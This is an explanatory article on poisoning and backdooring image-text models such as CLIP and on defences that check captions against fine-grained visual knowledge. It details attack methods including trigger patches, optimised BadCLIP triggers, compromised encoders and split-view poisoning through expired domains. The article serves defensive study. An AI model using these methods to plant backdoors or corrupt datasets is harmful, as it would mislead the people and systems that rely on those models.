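# Defending vision-language models against data poisoning and backdoors with fine-grained knowledge

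## Image-text models, poisoned pairs and fine-grained knowledge

An image-text model is a neural network that places images and texts in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog lies close to the sentence "a photo of a dog" and further from "a photo of a boat". The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. Developers use these models to label and search images. They also build them into generative vision-language models, which take an image and a prompt and write a caption or an answer.

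The training data comes from the web. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe gathering 400 million image-text pairs by searching public sources for texts containing any of 500,000 query terms. Nobody reads through a collection of that size, so someone who publishes a picture of a dog with a caption about a boat may teach the model something false. Data poisoning is doing this deliberately, and it takes very few pairs. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) used three false pairs among 3 million to change how a model classified one chosen image in 40% of trials. One family of defences checks whether the picture contains what the caption implies. If the caption mentions a boat, the picture should show a hull and probably water.

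### How CLIP learns from pairs

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which divides the image into small squares (image patches) and processes them together. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a vector with a fixed number of entries, which the model scales to length one. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is then their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

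For each training batch of N pairs, the encoders produce N image embeddings and N text embeddings, and the training program compares every image with every text. Of the N² similarities, N are for pairs in the dataset. The other N² − N are for mismatches that arise only because the pairs share a batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 others.

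Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ for a positive number, the temperature. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to caption $i$, out of all the captions in the batch, given image $i$. The second is the probability that it assigns to image $i$, out of all the images in the batch, given caption $i$. The negative logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0, so each term is a penalty that increases as the model gives the recorded pairing a lower probability. The loss is the average of all 2N penalties.

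The temperature sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. Suppose an image has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 and 0.05 with two others. At a temperature of 1, its own caption gets a probability of 38%. At 0.07, the initial value Radford and colleagues used before training adjusted it, its own caption gets 92%. Notation varies between papers. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for repairing corrupted models, multiplies by $\tau$ where the formula above divides by it.

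This formula treats the text paired with image $i$ as the correct caption, whether or not it is true. If a dog photograph is paired with "a small boat moored in the harbour", training moves the two embeddings together because doing so lowers the loss.

### Classifying and retrieving with the trained model

A trained CLIP model can classify images without any further training, by treating class names as captions. For each class the user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." and embeds it. For an image $x$, with $s(x,t_c)$ as its similarity to the caption $t_c$ for class $c$, the probability of that class is

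$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c'}e^{s(x,t_{c'})/\tau}}$$

and the model's answer is the class with the highest value. The field's term is zero-shot classification, because the model has seen no labelled examples prepared for the task. Wording makes some difference. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% in accuracy by using the sentence in place of the bare class name, and a further 3.5% by averaging over 80 different sentence templates. Their best model reached 76.2%. The 80 templates are public, and an attacker can use them too: Carlini and Terzis tried them as ready-made captions for false pairs.

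Retrieval ranks results by the same similarities. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an image search engine that embeds the user's words and returns the images with the closest embeddings. Retrieval can also take an image as the query and return a ranked list of captions. Zero-shot classification amounts to retrieval from a very short list of captions.

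### Poisoned pairs: from dogs to boats

An attacker might post photographs of dogs, each with a caption about a boat. Each of these is a poisoned pair, a training image and caption that someone has deliberately mismatched. If enough of these pairs enter the training set, the model places dog photographs near boat captions, including dog photographs that were not in the training set. This attack, called targeted poisoning, links chosen images or a whole class of images to a false concept, and it needs no special mark in the image.

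Yang and colleagues ran this attack under the name "boat2dog": they queried the model with boat texts and looked for dogs among the results. Ishmam and Thomas (2024), in *Semantic Shield*, one of the main knowledge-based defences, call it "dog2boat" and test with dog images, counting the boat captions that come back. Both kinds of query exploit the same sort of false pair. Carlini and Terzis studied a narrower version with one chosen image $x'$, which the attacker repeats with many captions from a set $C$ that all mention the false label:

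$$P=\{(x',c): c\in C\}$$

A backdoor works differently. The attacker takes varied images, say a dog, a street and a birthday cake, pastes the same small square into a corner of each, and captions them all as boats. With $b$ for the square and $\oplus$ for pasting it on, the poisoned pairs are

$$P=\{(x_i\oplus b,\,c): c\in C\}$$

The images have little in common except the square, so the model learns to associate the square with boats. After training, it classifies any image containing the square as a boat, but still recognises a dog in an image without it. The square is called the trigger. Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard of 16 × 16 pixels. A trigger of this shape is often called a patch, but it is unrelated to the image patches of a vision transformer. Other triggers are faint changes spread over the whole image. Ishmam and Thomas tested two of these, one that warps the image slightly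 and one that coarsens its colours. For an optimised trigger, the attacker computes a pattern that the model already treats as similar to a boat, so the model has less to learn from the false captions. The best-known example is BadCLIP, by Liang and colleagues (2024), which shares its name with an unrelated attack on prompt learning.

For a defender, the two kinds of attack differ most in which tests reveal them. If class-wide targeted poisoning is aimed at dogs, the model makes errors on ordinary photographs of dogs, and a test on dogs would reveal it. A backdoored model passes every test that lacks the trigger. A model poisoned to get a single image wrong also passes, unless the test includes that image.

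Most of this research assumes that an attacker can add pairs to the training data but cannot control the training. Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know the model's design. In *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) also limit the attacker to adding pairs, but they don't assume that the design is unknown to the attacker. They note that some other papers let the attacker alter the training process. Someone who downloads a trained model usually cannot tell whether an attacker poisoned its data or altered its training.

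### What fine-grained knowledge is, and why it might help

Measuring the similarity between the image and the whole caption with an existing CLIP model is an obvious but limited way to check a pair. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the distributions of these scores for clean and poisoned pairs overlap substantially. This is not very surprising, since many honest web captions describe their images loosely or hardly at all.

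Fine-grained knowledge breaks a caption into smaller items that can be checked separately against the image: attributes, parts, relations, descriptions of a class, or questions about any of these. "A small boat moored in the harbour" implies a hull, a rope, water underneath and perhaps a mast, none of which appear in a photograph of a dog on a lawn. Ishmam and Thomas call each item a knowledge element. For a true caption about a dog digging in the dirt, their list includes a long tail, a fur coat, and sharp nails and teeth, and a real picture of a dog will show most of these.

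Ishmam and Thomas give a second argument that applies to backdoors. The trigger covers different things in different images, a paw in one and teeth in another, so it isn't consistently paired with any single element. The region under the trigger should also match the elements of the false caption poorly, because a checkerboard doesn't look like a hull or water. If the model relies only on regions that match some element, it has less opportunity to learn the trigger.

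The "knowledge" in these methods is mostly text that a language model writes or phrases that a parser extracts from the caption. It seldom comes from a curated knowledge graph, a database of facts and relations that people have checked. In *Semantic Shield* (2024), Ishmam and Thomas prompt Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, to list low-level visual attributes and parts. The prompt, printed in the paper's supplement, includes the caption but not the image. The list therefore describes what pictures with such a caption usually contain, so it can expose a false caption but will sometimes count against a true one. For example, a list for "boat" might include a mast, which a kayak lacks, and the supplement's list for a passenger bus includes headlights, which a photograph taken from behind won't show.

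Checking an image for the elements its caption implies works poorly in some cases. A photograph of a dog on a jetty, falsely captioned as a boat, could pass because it shows water and perhaps a hull. If the attacker pastes the trigger onto real photographs of boats, the caption is true and every element is present. Ishmam and Thomas themselves expect trouble with charts and abstract text, which don't imply clear elements. Relations are probably harder to check than parts, at least with CLIP, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that CLIP preserves which objects are present more reliably than how they combine.

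A defense can also make fine-grained comparisons without outside knowledge. Zhang and colleagues compare image patches directly with the words of the caption. Their method can detect that "boat" matches no part of the picture, but it has no list of the parts a boat should have, such as a hull.

### Where a defender can act

A defender can act on the training data, the training process, the finished model or the images the model receives in use. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) divides defenses for generative models the same way, into data sanitization, robust training, representation auditing and inference-time monitoring, and concludes that a combination is probably necessary.

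To screen the data, the defender needs the image-text pairs and a way to score them. Chen and colleagues assume that the defender has pretrained image and text encoders but doesn't know the trigger, the target class or which pairs are false. The encoders must be trustworthy, which is not guaranteed if they were also trained on web data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) avoids this requirement by first training a model on the suspect data and then searching that model's embeddings for outliers, but this adds a training run.

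Defending a model during training requires the data, control of the training code and the computing power to run it. Knowledge-based methods also require the knowledge elements. Few users of image-text models have all of these, because most download a model that someone else trained.

To defend a model that has already been trained, the defender needs its weights and, to repair it, usually a small set of clean pairs. Wang and colleagues define the task this way and assume the defender has no access to the poisoned data, the trigger or the target class. "Small" is relative, since they used 20,000 ImageNet samples for their own method and 500,000 image-text pairs for several of the methods they compared it with.

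Checking incoming images requires the least access and data. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) presents CLIPGuard, which works without the model's parameters, gradients, raw output scores or any clean validation data. However, this kind of defence leaves the backdoor in the model and has to run on every image for as long as the model is in use.

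### How to read the scores

Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Wang and colleagues leave out images that already belong to that class, because labelling them correctly doesn't show that the attack worked. For the one-image attack, the rate is a share of models instead of images. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the fraction that misclassified the chosen image. Clean accuracy is accuracy on images without a trigger, and a defence should leave it nearly unchanged. Both measures are needed because a model that answers at random has a very low attack success rate.

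Retrieval needs its own measures, Hit@k and Recall@k. Hit@k is the share of attacked queries for which the attacker's target appears among the top k results, so the defender wants it low. It can vary considerably with k. In the dog-to-boat test that Ishmam and Thomas ran on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the undefended model ranked a boat caption first for 18% of the dog images and within the top ten for 82%. Recall@k is the share of ordinary queries whose true partner appears in the top k, so higher is better. Yang and colleagues call both measures Hit@K, so readers of their tables have to check whether a figure refers to attacked or ordinary queries.

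Screening methods sort pairs into clean and poisoned. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned pairs that the method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it flags by mistake. Both rise as the defender lowers the suspicion score needed to flag a pair. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

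A filter with a high AUROC can still remove far more clean pairs than poisoned ones, because poisoned pairs are so rare. Suppose 300 of 3 million pairs are poisoned, the proportion in one of Carlini and Terzis's backdoor attacks. A filter that catches 99% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones removes 297 poisoned pairs and about 30,000 clean ones, and misses three poisoned pairs. Three remaining pairs may be harmless in a backdoor attack, but the one-image attack used only three in total. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 100%, which is the share of clean pairs the defender loses when the filter catches every poisoned pair.

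## How poisoned pairs and triggers change a model

A few false pairs can have a large effect because the contrastive loss doesn't treat all pairs alike. Write p for the probability that the model gives to an image's recorded caption. If the similarity between the two rises slightly, the penalty on that image falls at a rate of

$$\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

After some training, most correctly matched pairs have a p close to 1 and barely change the model. A mismatched pair still has a p close to 0, so it changes the model a lot each time it appears in a batch.

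### Why the trigger is the cheapest thing to learn

The photographs of the dog, the street and the birthday cake each have the same small square and a boat caption. During training, the model compares each photograph with four captions: the boat caption, its true description and two unrelated ones. A half-trained model gives the photograph a similarity of 0.30 with its true description and 0.05 with each of the other three. At a temperature of 0.07, the boat caption gets a probability of 2.6%, and the penalty is 3.65. When an ordinary dog photograph is paired with its true description and compared with the same four captions, the paired caption gets 92% and the penalty is 0.08. The rate (1 − p)/τ is 13.9 for the false pair and 1.1 for the true one.

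Training can reduce the penalty on the false dog pair in at least two ways. It can raise the similarity between boat captions and any image that looks like a dog, or between boat captions and any image that contains the square. The table gives the penalties if either similarity rises by 0.40, counting only the image-to-caption half of the loss.

| What the model learns | Dog with the square, captioned as a boat | Ordinary dog, honest caption |
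|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3.65 | 0.08 |
| Dogs go with boat captions | 0.12 | 2.26 |
| The square goes with boat captions | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Linking dogs to boats lowers the loss by about 3.5 on the false dog pair but raises it by about 2.2 on every correct dog pair. Two correct dog pairs for each false one are enough to increase the total loss, and a web collection will have thousands. This link also doesn't lower the loss on the false street and cake pairs. Linking the square to boats lowers the loss on all three false pairs without raising it on the correct pairs, since none of them contains the square.

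A real encoder doesn't have separate features for dogs and squares, but measurements on trained models fit this account. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) compared 500 ImageNet photographs with copies that had a faint trigger added. The reported distances work out to an average cosine similarity between the two versions of 0.80 in a model trained on clean data and 0.19 in a poisoned model. The triggered photographs formed their own cluster in the poisoned model, which largely stopped using the rest of the picture when the trigger was present.

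Targeted poisoning doesn't add a trigger square to images. When the target is a single image, the attacker repeats that image across the poisoned pairs, and the model can link it to the false captions without competition because no honest pair contains it. When the target is a whole class, the false pairs compete with honest pairs about the same class, which probably makes the attack harder. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives a related account in terms of gradients, the directions in which each pair pushes the model's weights. Honest pairs from one category push in similar directions, so the model learns that category quickly. The clean data doesn't reinforce poisoned pairs in this way, and training on them moves their images away from other images of the same kind. Several defences try to exploit these differences.

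### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis first posted the founding result in June 2021. They trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, which contains 3 million captioned web images. For targeted poisoning, they picked a random image, gave it a random ImageNet class as its false label, and inserted between 1 and 512 false pairs. With three pairs, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. On a collection of 15 million images, 15 pairs succeeded 20% of the time. By their comparison, a similar attack on semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training images have labels, must poison a share of the data 1,000 times larger.

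Their backdoor attack needed more poisoned pairs, reaching a 50% success rate with 300 (0.01% of the data). None of the poisoned or backdoored models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary images.

These attacks use varied captions so that training changes the image encoder, which is the only change that helps this attacker. To lower the loss, training can bring a false pair together by moving either the image's embedding or the caption's. If the false captions are all different, changing how the model embeds the image or trigger they share is simpler than changing how it embeds every caption.

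When Carlini and Terzis held the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong up to about a million pairs and then weakened. The attack therefore seems to need a minimum number of poisoned pairs, above which their share of the dataset matters much less. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, while one with 30 million learned it every time. Both are small by current standards.

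### Getting false pairs into a real dataset

These experiments assume that the attacker can get pairs into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could do this. Collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have expired, so anyone can buy them and serve different images. This is called split-view poisoning, because people who download the dataset later see different images from those its compilers saw. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M. The researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

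Someone who buys domains can change the images hosted there but not the captions, which are fixed in the dataset's list. To test whether changing the images is enough, Carlini and colleagues looked for captions in LAION-400M that already mentioned the desired false label and whose images sat on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of those images in their own copy, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack changed the label of the chosen image in 60% of cases. This figure is rough because it comes from one model and ten target classes, but it shows that the attack can work at over a hundred times the scale of the 2021 experiments.

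They found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack in practice. They searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for domains that had changed both their owner and their images. The only match in Conceptual Captions belonged to a domain speculator serving advertisements. For LAION-400M, they could inspect only a sample of the changed domains.

A dataset's maintainers can block the swap by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the ten datasets now support such checks. However, the check also rejects images that a website has only resized or re-encoded, and images change often. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M no longer closely matched their originals. A hash also doesn't help if the image was already false when the maintainers indexed it, so defenders still need to inspect the pairs themselves.

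### One false link or several

Yang and colleagues targeted image search. They fine-tuned OpenAI's trained CLIP on small collections of captioned images, so their poisoning rates are well above those of Carlini and Terzis. On COCO they used 1,420 poisoned pairs, about 0.24% of the data.

In the simplest version, the attacker wants texts about boats to return one particular photograph of a dog. That photograph appeared in the top ten for 78% of the test texts, against a baseline of 4%. When the aim was to return any dog, including dogs the model had not seen in training, the rate was 52%, against a baseline of 12%. Only about 1% of these dogs ranked first, so a user would mostly find them lower on the first page of results. Yang and colleagues then planted two false links together, from boats to dogs and from zebras to trains, at a combined poisoning rate of 0.52%. The two attacks succeeded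 at rates of 60% and 52%, respectively. A defence that searches for only one suspicious target class would leave the other link in place.

Two of their side experiments are useful to a defender. Freezing one of the encoders during fine-tuning doesn't block the attack. The top-ten rate was still 46% when only the image encoder could change and 50% when only the text encoder could. Across all combinations of 20 classes, "person" was the hardest false target. Many pictures with other labels also contain people, so there were far more clean pairs to counteract the poisoned ones, which is consistent with the worked example.

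### Attacks to plan for, by the trace they leave

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) divides triggers into visible and invisible ones. Defenders can rarely inspect images one by one, so it is more useful to ask what evidence an attack leaves in the image, the caption or the weights.

Success rates on undefended models don't distinguish the attacks very well. The table compares two experiments that used "banana" as the target. Bansal and colleagues trained models from scratch on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 pairs, also with 1,500 poisoned.

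| Trigger | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNet) | 99.94% | 96.34% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image (Blended) | 99.45% | 97.69% |
| Slight warp of the whole image (WaNet) | 99.17% | not tested |
| Patch on images whose captions already fit (label-consistent) | 83.58% | not tested |
| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | not tested | 98.81% |

The models in the first column were weak, with about 19% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while those in the second reached about 59%. Nearly every attack has a success rate close to 100% in both columns.

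#### Visible patches

A 16 × 16 pixel patch covers about 0.5% of an image of the usual size. It is the easiest trigger to defend against because it leaves a repeated pattern in one spot and a caption that doesn't fit the rest of the picture. Even so, its location may not be predictable. When Carlini and Terzis placed the patch at random positions in enough training images, the backdoor worked wherever the patch appeared at test time, so masking one corner of incoming images wouldn't help.

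#### Faint changes to the whole image

Ishmam and Thomas tested two triggers, WaNet, which warps the image, and BPP, which coarsens its colours. Neither leaves a spot in the image to find or cut out, though the false caption remains as a trace. The knowledge-based argument against backdoors depends on the assumption that some region contains only the trigger and therefore matches none of the caption's elements. These triggers weaken that assumption, since every region of a warped image contains both the trigger and real content.

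#### Captions that fit the image

In a label-consistent attack, the attacker leaves the captions unchanged and adds the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* uses the term "clean-label attack" for this. Bansal and colleagues put a patch on 1,500 images with "banana" in the caption, and the resulting model labelled 84% of triggered test images as bananas.

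This attack is the hardest for knowledge-based defences to handle because, as with a trigger pasted onto real boats, the picture shows what the caption implies. The defender has to find the trigger or its effect on the model. The attack was also the least successful in the table, although 84% is still far too high to ignore. Its lower success rate may be because a real banana already matches the caption, so the pair's loss is low and learning the patch reduces it less.

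#### Optimised triggers

BadCLIP's trigger is also a 16 × 16 patch, but the attacker computes its pattern so that the original CLIP model already places triggered images near banana captions and real photographs of bananas. Without a defence, this trigger works barely better than a plain patch, but the model has to change less to learn it. Liang and colleagues designed it to undermine two kinds of defence. Detectors that look for abnormal behaviour in the weights depend on the backdoor causing a noticeable change, and fine-tuning on clean data depends on real banana photographs conflicting with what the model learned from the poisoned ones.

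BadCLIP's backdoor also carries over to other uses of the encoder. Developers often keep CLIP's image encoder fixed and train a simple new classifier on top of it. In that setting, the older triggers compared with BadCLIP succeeded less than 0.2% of the time, while BadCLIP succeeded 99% of the time. So a new classifier that stops plain patch triggers may not stop other backdoors.

The trigger could also get past a knowledge-based defence that uses a CLIP model to check the regions of an image. That model may classify the patch as something banana-like, and the region under the trigger would then match the false caption. How much this happens is an empirical question, and probably depends on how similar the checking model is to the one the attacker used.

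An unrelated attack, also called *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024), targets prompt learning, in which a developer adapts CLIP to a task by training the prompts instead of the model. Results for one attack are not evidence about the other.

#### Compromised vision encoders

In the last kind of attack, the attacker alters an image encoder's weights directly and needs no false captions. One example is BadVision, presented in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025), where the attacker starts with a clean encoder and publishes the altered version. The trigger is noise too faint to see, and any image that contains it gets nearly the same embedding as a target image the attacker chose. Many generative vision-language models use a published encoder without changing it, so they inherit the backdoor, and the attacker doesn't need to know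 in advance which models those will be. Liu and Zhang report a success rate above 99% on such models.

BadVision weakens the assumption that screening the training data is enough to deal with poisoning, because a model can carry a backdoor even when all of the developer's own pairs are clean. BadVision also gives the attacker finer control than false captions do. Liu and Zhang applied Carlini and Terzis's poisoned-caption backdoor to a CLIP encoder and measured how similar triggered images became to a chosen target image. The average similarity on COCO photographs rose only from 0.120 to 0.126. Poisoned captions can make an encoder associate the trigger with "banana", but they don't make it reproduce the colours and background of a particular photograph.

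The shape of the trigger also affects which tests of the weights will work. Wang and colleagues tested two backdoored encoders with perturbations computed only from clean images, without knowing the trigger or the target. On a BadVision model, perturbing the whole image raised the probability of the attacker's class by 30.6 percentage points, while a local patch raised it by 0.03 points. On a BadCLIP model, the patch raised it by 3.4 points and the whole-image perturbation by 0.1. These results cover only one model of each kind, but they suggest that a defender who tests only for patches could easily miss a whole-image trigger.

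### Stating a threat model

Two defences that are both said to stop backdoors may have been tested against quite different attackers. It helps to write down the answers to these questions before comparing defences or choosing one.

- Who controls the training data? The attacker may be able to add whole pairs, or only to swap the images behind existing captions. It also matters whether the plan includes captions that fit their images, since a mismatch filter has little to work with there.
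- Who controls the training? An attacker limited to the data has to rely on the ordinary contrastive loss. Liang and colleagues assume control of the training process, although they say that their attack also works through the data alone. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a later attack built to persist, also assumes complete control.
- Who controls the checkpoint, the file of trained weights that a developer downloads? If the attacker published it, there may be no poisoned pairs to inspect.
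- What does the attacker want to change: one image, a whole class, several classes, or any image with a trigger?
- How many poisoned pairs are there, and what share of the data are they? Both numbers matter. Carlini and Terzis found that a fixed count kept working as the dataset grew, while Yang and colleagues found that at a fixed rate the size of the dataset made little difference. The rates in use also vary enormously. Chen and colleagues test their filter at 0.5%, which is ten times the rate in the from-scratch experiments of Bansal and colleagues and 5,000 times the three pairs in 3 million. A filter that learns what poisoned pairs look like from the pairs themselves may do worse when there are only a few.
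- What does the attacker know about the defence? Results against older triggers come from attackers who weren't trying to get past it. An adaptive attack, which someone designs with the defence in mind, is a harder test. Liang and colleagues built BadCLIP with clean fine-tuning in mind, and it still succeeded 89.6% of the time after the CleanCLIP repair, which had cut a plain patch to 17.1%.

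## Extracting the attributes, parts and relations that a caption implies

The caption "a small boat moored in the harbour" doesn't contain the word "hull", so a defender who wants to look for one has to get the word elsewhere. A language model can add it from general knowledge of boats, whereas a parser can only use words already in the caption. Some procedures start from the caption, which an attacker may have written, while others start from a class name the defender chose.

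### Listing visible details with a language model

Ishmam and Thomas produce their knowledge elements in two steps. First, Vicuna lists 25 candidates for a caption or an object category without access to the image. Then a vision transformer and a BERT text encoder, both fine-tuned on a small separate set of image-text pairs, score each candidate's similarity to the image, and only the top five are kept. The second step can remove "mast" from the list for a boat when the image shows a kayak.

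For Flickr30k, a collection of about 32,000 photographs with five captions each, the prompt takes one caption at a time and includes worked examples. The sample answer for a caption about a golden retriever playing fetch on a sunny field lists golden fur, a ball or stick, green grass, bright sunlight, and sharp teeth or paws. The answer for a man hitting a ball with a baseball bat lists a white ball with red stitching, a wooden bat, a man wearing a helmet, and grass or infield dirt. The printed prompt sets a minimum of four or five elements, so anyone reproducing the method will probably have to change it to get 25 elements.

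The COCO procedure prompts Vicuna once per object category with the question "What are useful visual features for distinguishing a category name in a photo?" The resulting 80 lists of features cover more than 600,000 captions. This takes much less computation than the Flickr30k procedure, but it depends on the object labels that annotators gave the COCO images. Image-caption pairs scraped from the web have no such labels, so the Flickr30k procedure is closer to what most defenders would need.

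### Splitting a caption into subject, relation and object

A parser is enough if the defender already trusts the captions. *CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) repairs backdoored models by fine-tuning them on clean image-caption pairs. It also generates two extra texts, one true and one false, for some of those pairs.

To write the true text, they run the caption through SceneGraphParser, an open-source program that finds the subject, the object, the verb that relates them and any adjectives. "A brown dog is chasing a red ball across the lawn" would become something like "brown dog chasing red ball". They keep the main verb and the key nouns but may drop adjectives. If the caption is very simple, such as "a picture of an apple", they keep only "apple".

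To write the false text, they make one of three changes at random: new adjectives, a new relational verb, or new nouns for the subject and object. With a new verb, for example, the dog might now be burying the ball. If the caption has no verb, they make one of the other changes. The new words come from lists of 3,000 terms each, which they built with ChatGPT and WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning. They use all three kinds of change because a defender doesn't know whether the attacker exploited an object, an attribute or a relation.

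Extraction is run on only 1,000 of the 500,000 fine-tuning pairs in each round, or 3,000 when the attack is BadCLIP, so it takes very little computation. But the parser adds no outside knowledge, and a template with one subject, one verb and one object loses much of a long caption. A random replacement can also be true by accident. If "brown dog" becomes "young dog" and the dog is young, the "false" text describes the picture correctly.

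### Describing classes instead of captions

An image that arrives while a model is in use has no caption, so *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from the names of the classes the model can choose between. It prompts GPT-4 for several sentences about each class. The sample answer for goldfish covers colour, body shape, fins, scales and swimming behaviour, and the prompt rules out empty statements such as that goldfish are living things.

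A second prompt is used to generate one short sentence unrelated to the class, which is added to the usual template. For goldfish, the text becomes "A photo of a goldfish" followed by a description of sunlight and shadows on a city street. The detector compares an image's similarity to the two kinds of text, because the change in wording affects this similarity less for triggered images than for clean ones.

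In tests with "ant" as the attacker's target, using five descriptions per class instead of one raised the average AUROC over four attacks from 0.950 to 0.964. The length of the unrelated sentence had a larger effect. Raising its limit from 10 words to 30 lowered the average from 0.950 to 0.862, and lowered the AUROC for the faint Blended trigger from 0.887 to 0.644.

Accurate descriptions can still be poor inputs for CLIP. One backdoored model classified 54% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly with the plain template and 48% with GPT-4's descriptions. It is therefore worth testing generated text on clean images before relying on it.

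An attacker who can only add training pairs cannot influence these descriptions, because the prompts contain no scraped text. But the defender must know the classes in advance, which is easy for a classifier and much harder for a search engine that accepts any query.

### Turning a label or caption into questions

Instead of comparing phrases with an image, a defender can put questions about it to a generative vision-language model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC* (short for Versatile Data Cleanser), do this for datasets with class labels:

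1. They pick general requests from fixed templates, such as a request to describe the image briefly, and have ChatGPT write questions specific to the label. For "airplane", one is "Is the object in the image designed for flying in the air?"
2. The vision-language model answers each question about the image.
3. A program searches the answers to the label-specific questions for "yes" or "no". ChatGPT judges whether the answers to the general requests fit the label.
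4. The image's score is the share of answers that match the expected ones, and images below a threshold are removed from the dataset.

In tests with six triggers, this procedure caught more than 99.8% of the poisoned images. It also flagged 2.75% of the clean images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and 1.55% of those in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These false-alarm rates roughly measure how often the questions or answers fail on a correctly labelled image.

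Captions are harder to check than labels because they vary in length and can be partly right. *HMGIE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later method from an overlapping team, gives examples of VDC accepting long captions that contain an error. One caption calls a grassy airfield barren, and another gives the word "CIRCUS" on a trailer as "SHOW". A whole-caption similarity score has trouble with short captions too. In one example, the score was nearly the same whether the caption said "SUV" or "truck".

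In HMGIE, a language model first turns the caption into a graph. The nodes represent elements such as objects, places, events and attributes, and the edges represent relations such as actions, positions, quantities and part-whole links. The language model then uses the graph to write simple questions with reference answers, and a vision-language model answers the questions from the image. After each round, the system marks which nodes and edges the questions have covered. The language model then writes more detailed questions about the rest, and this repeats until everything is covered or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

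A pair passes only if every answer is correct, which is very strict. If the vision-language model answers each question about an honest pair correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, only 67% of honest pairs would pass a 20-question check. VDC's vote has the opposite weakness, since a caption with one false word and many true details could still get a high score. HMGIE also produces a graded accuracy score, which weights answers by level and by the model's confidence. For noisy web data, a threshold on that score is probably more practical than requiring every answer to be correct.

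### One photograph with an honest caption and a false one

The example photograph shows a brown dog digging in a garden, with a wooden fence and blue sky behind it. The correct caption is "a brown dog digging in the dirt", and the attacker's caption is "a small boat moored in the harbour". The table gives an illustrative result for each procedure that takes the caption as input, using 8 candidate elements instead of 25.

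| Output | Honest caption | False caption |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate elements | brown fur, long tail, paws, floppy ears, loose soil, collar, ball, sharp teeth | hull, mast, rope, water, wooden planks, blue sky, jetty, other boats |
| Five kept | brown fur, long tail, paws, floppy ears, loose soil | wooden planks, blue sky, rope, water, jetty |
| Parsed caption | brown dog / digging in / dirt | small boat / moored in / harbour |
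| Altered caption | brown dog / sleeping in / dirt | small boat / sinking in / harbour |
| Questions (expected answer: yes) | Does the animal have four legs? Is it digging? | Can the object float on water? Is it tied up? |

All five elements kept for the honest caption are visible. For the false caption, only the planks and the sky are visible, and the planks belong to the fence. The other three were kept only because the ranking has to fill five places. Selection therefore raises the share of visible elements from 5 in 8 to 5 in 5 for the honest caption and from 2 in 8 to 2 in 5 for the false one. With 25 candidates, loose matches such as "brown wood" or "natural light" are more likely, so the list for a false caption could match the image better than the caption does. The defender therefore needs the similarity values as well as the ranking.

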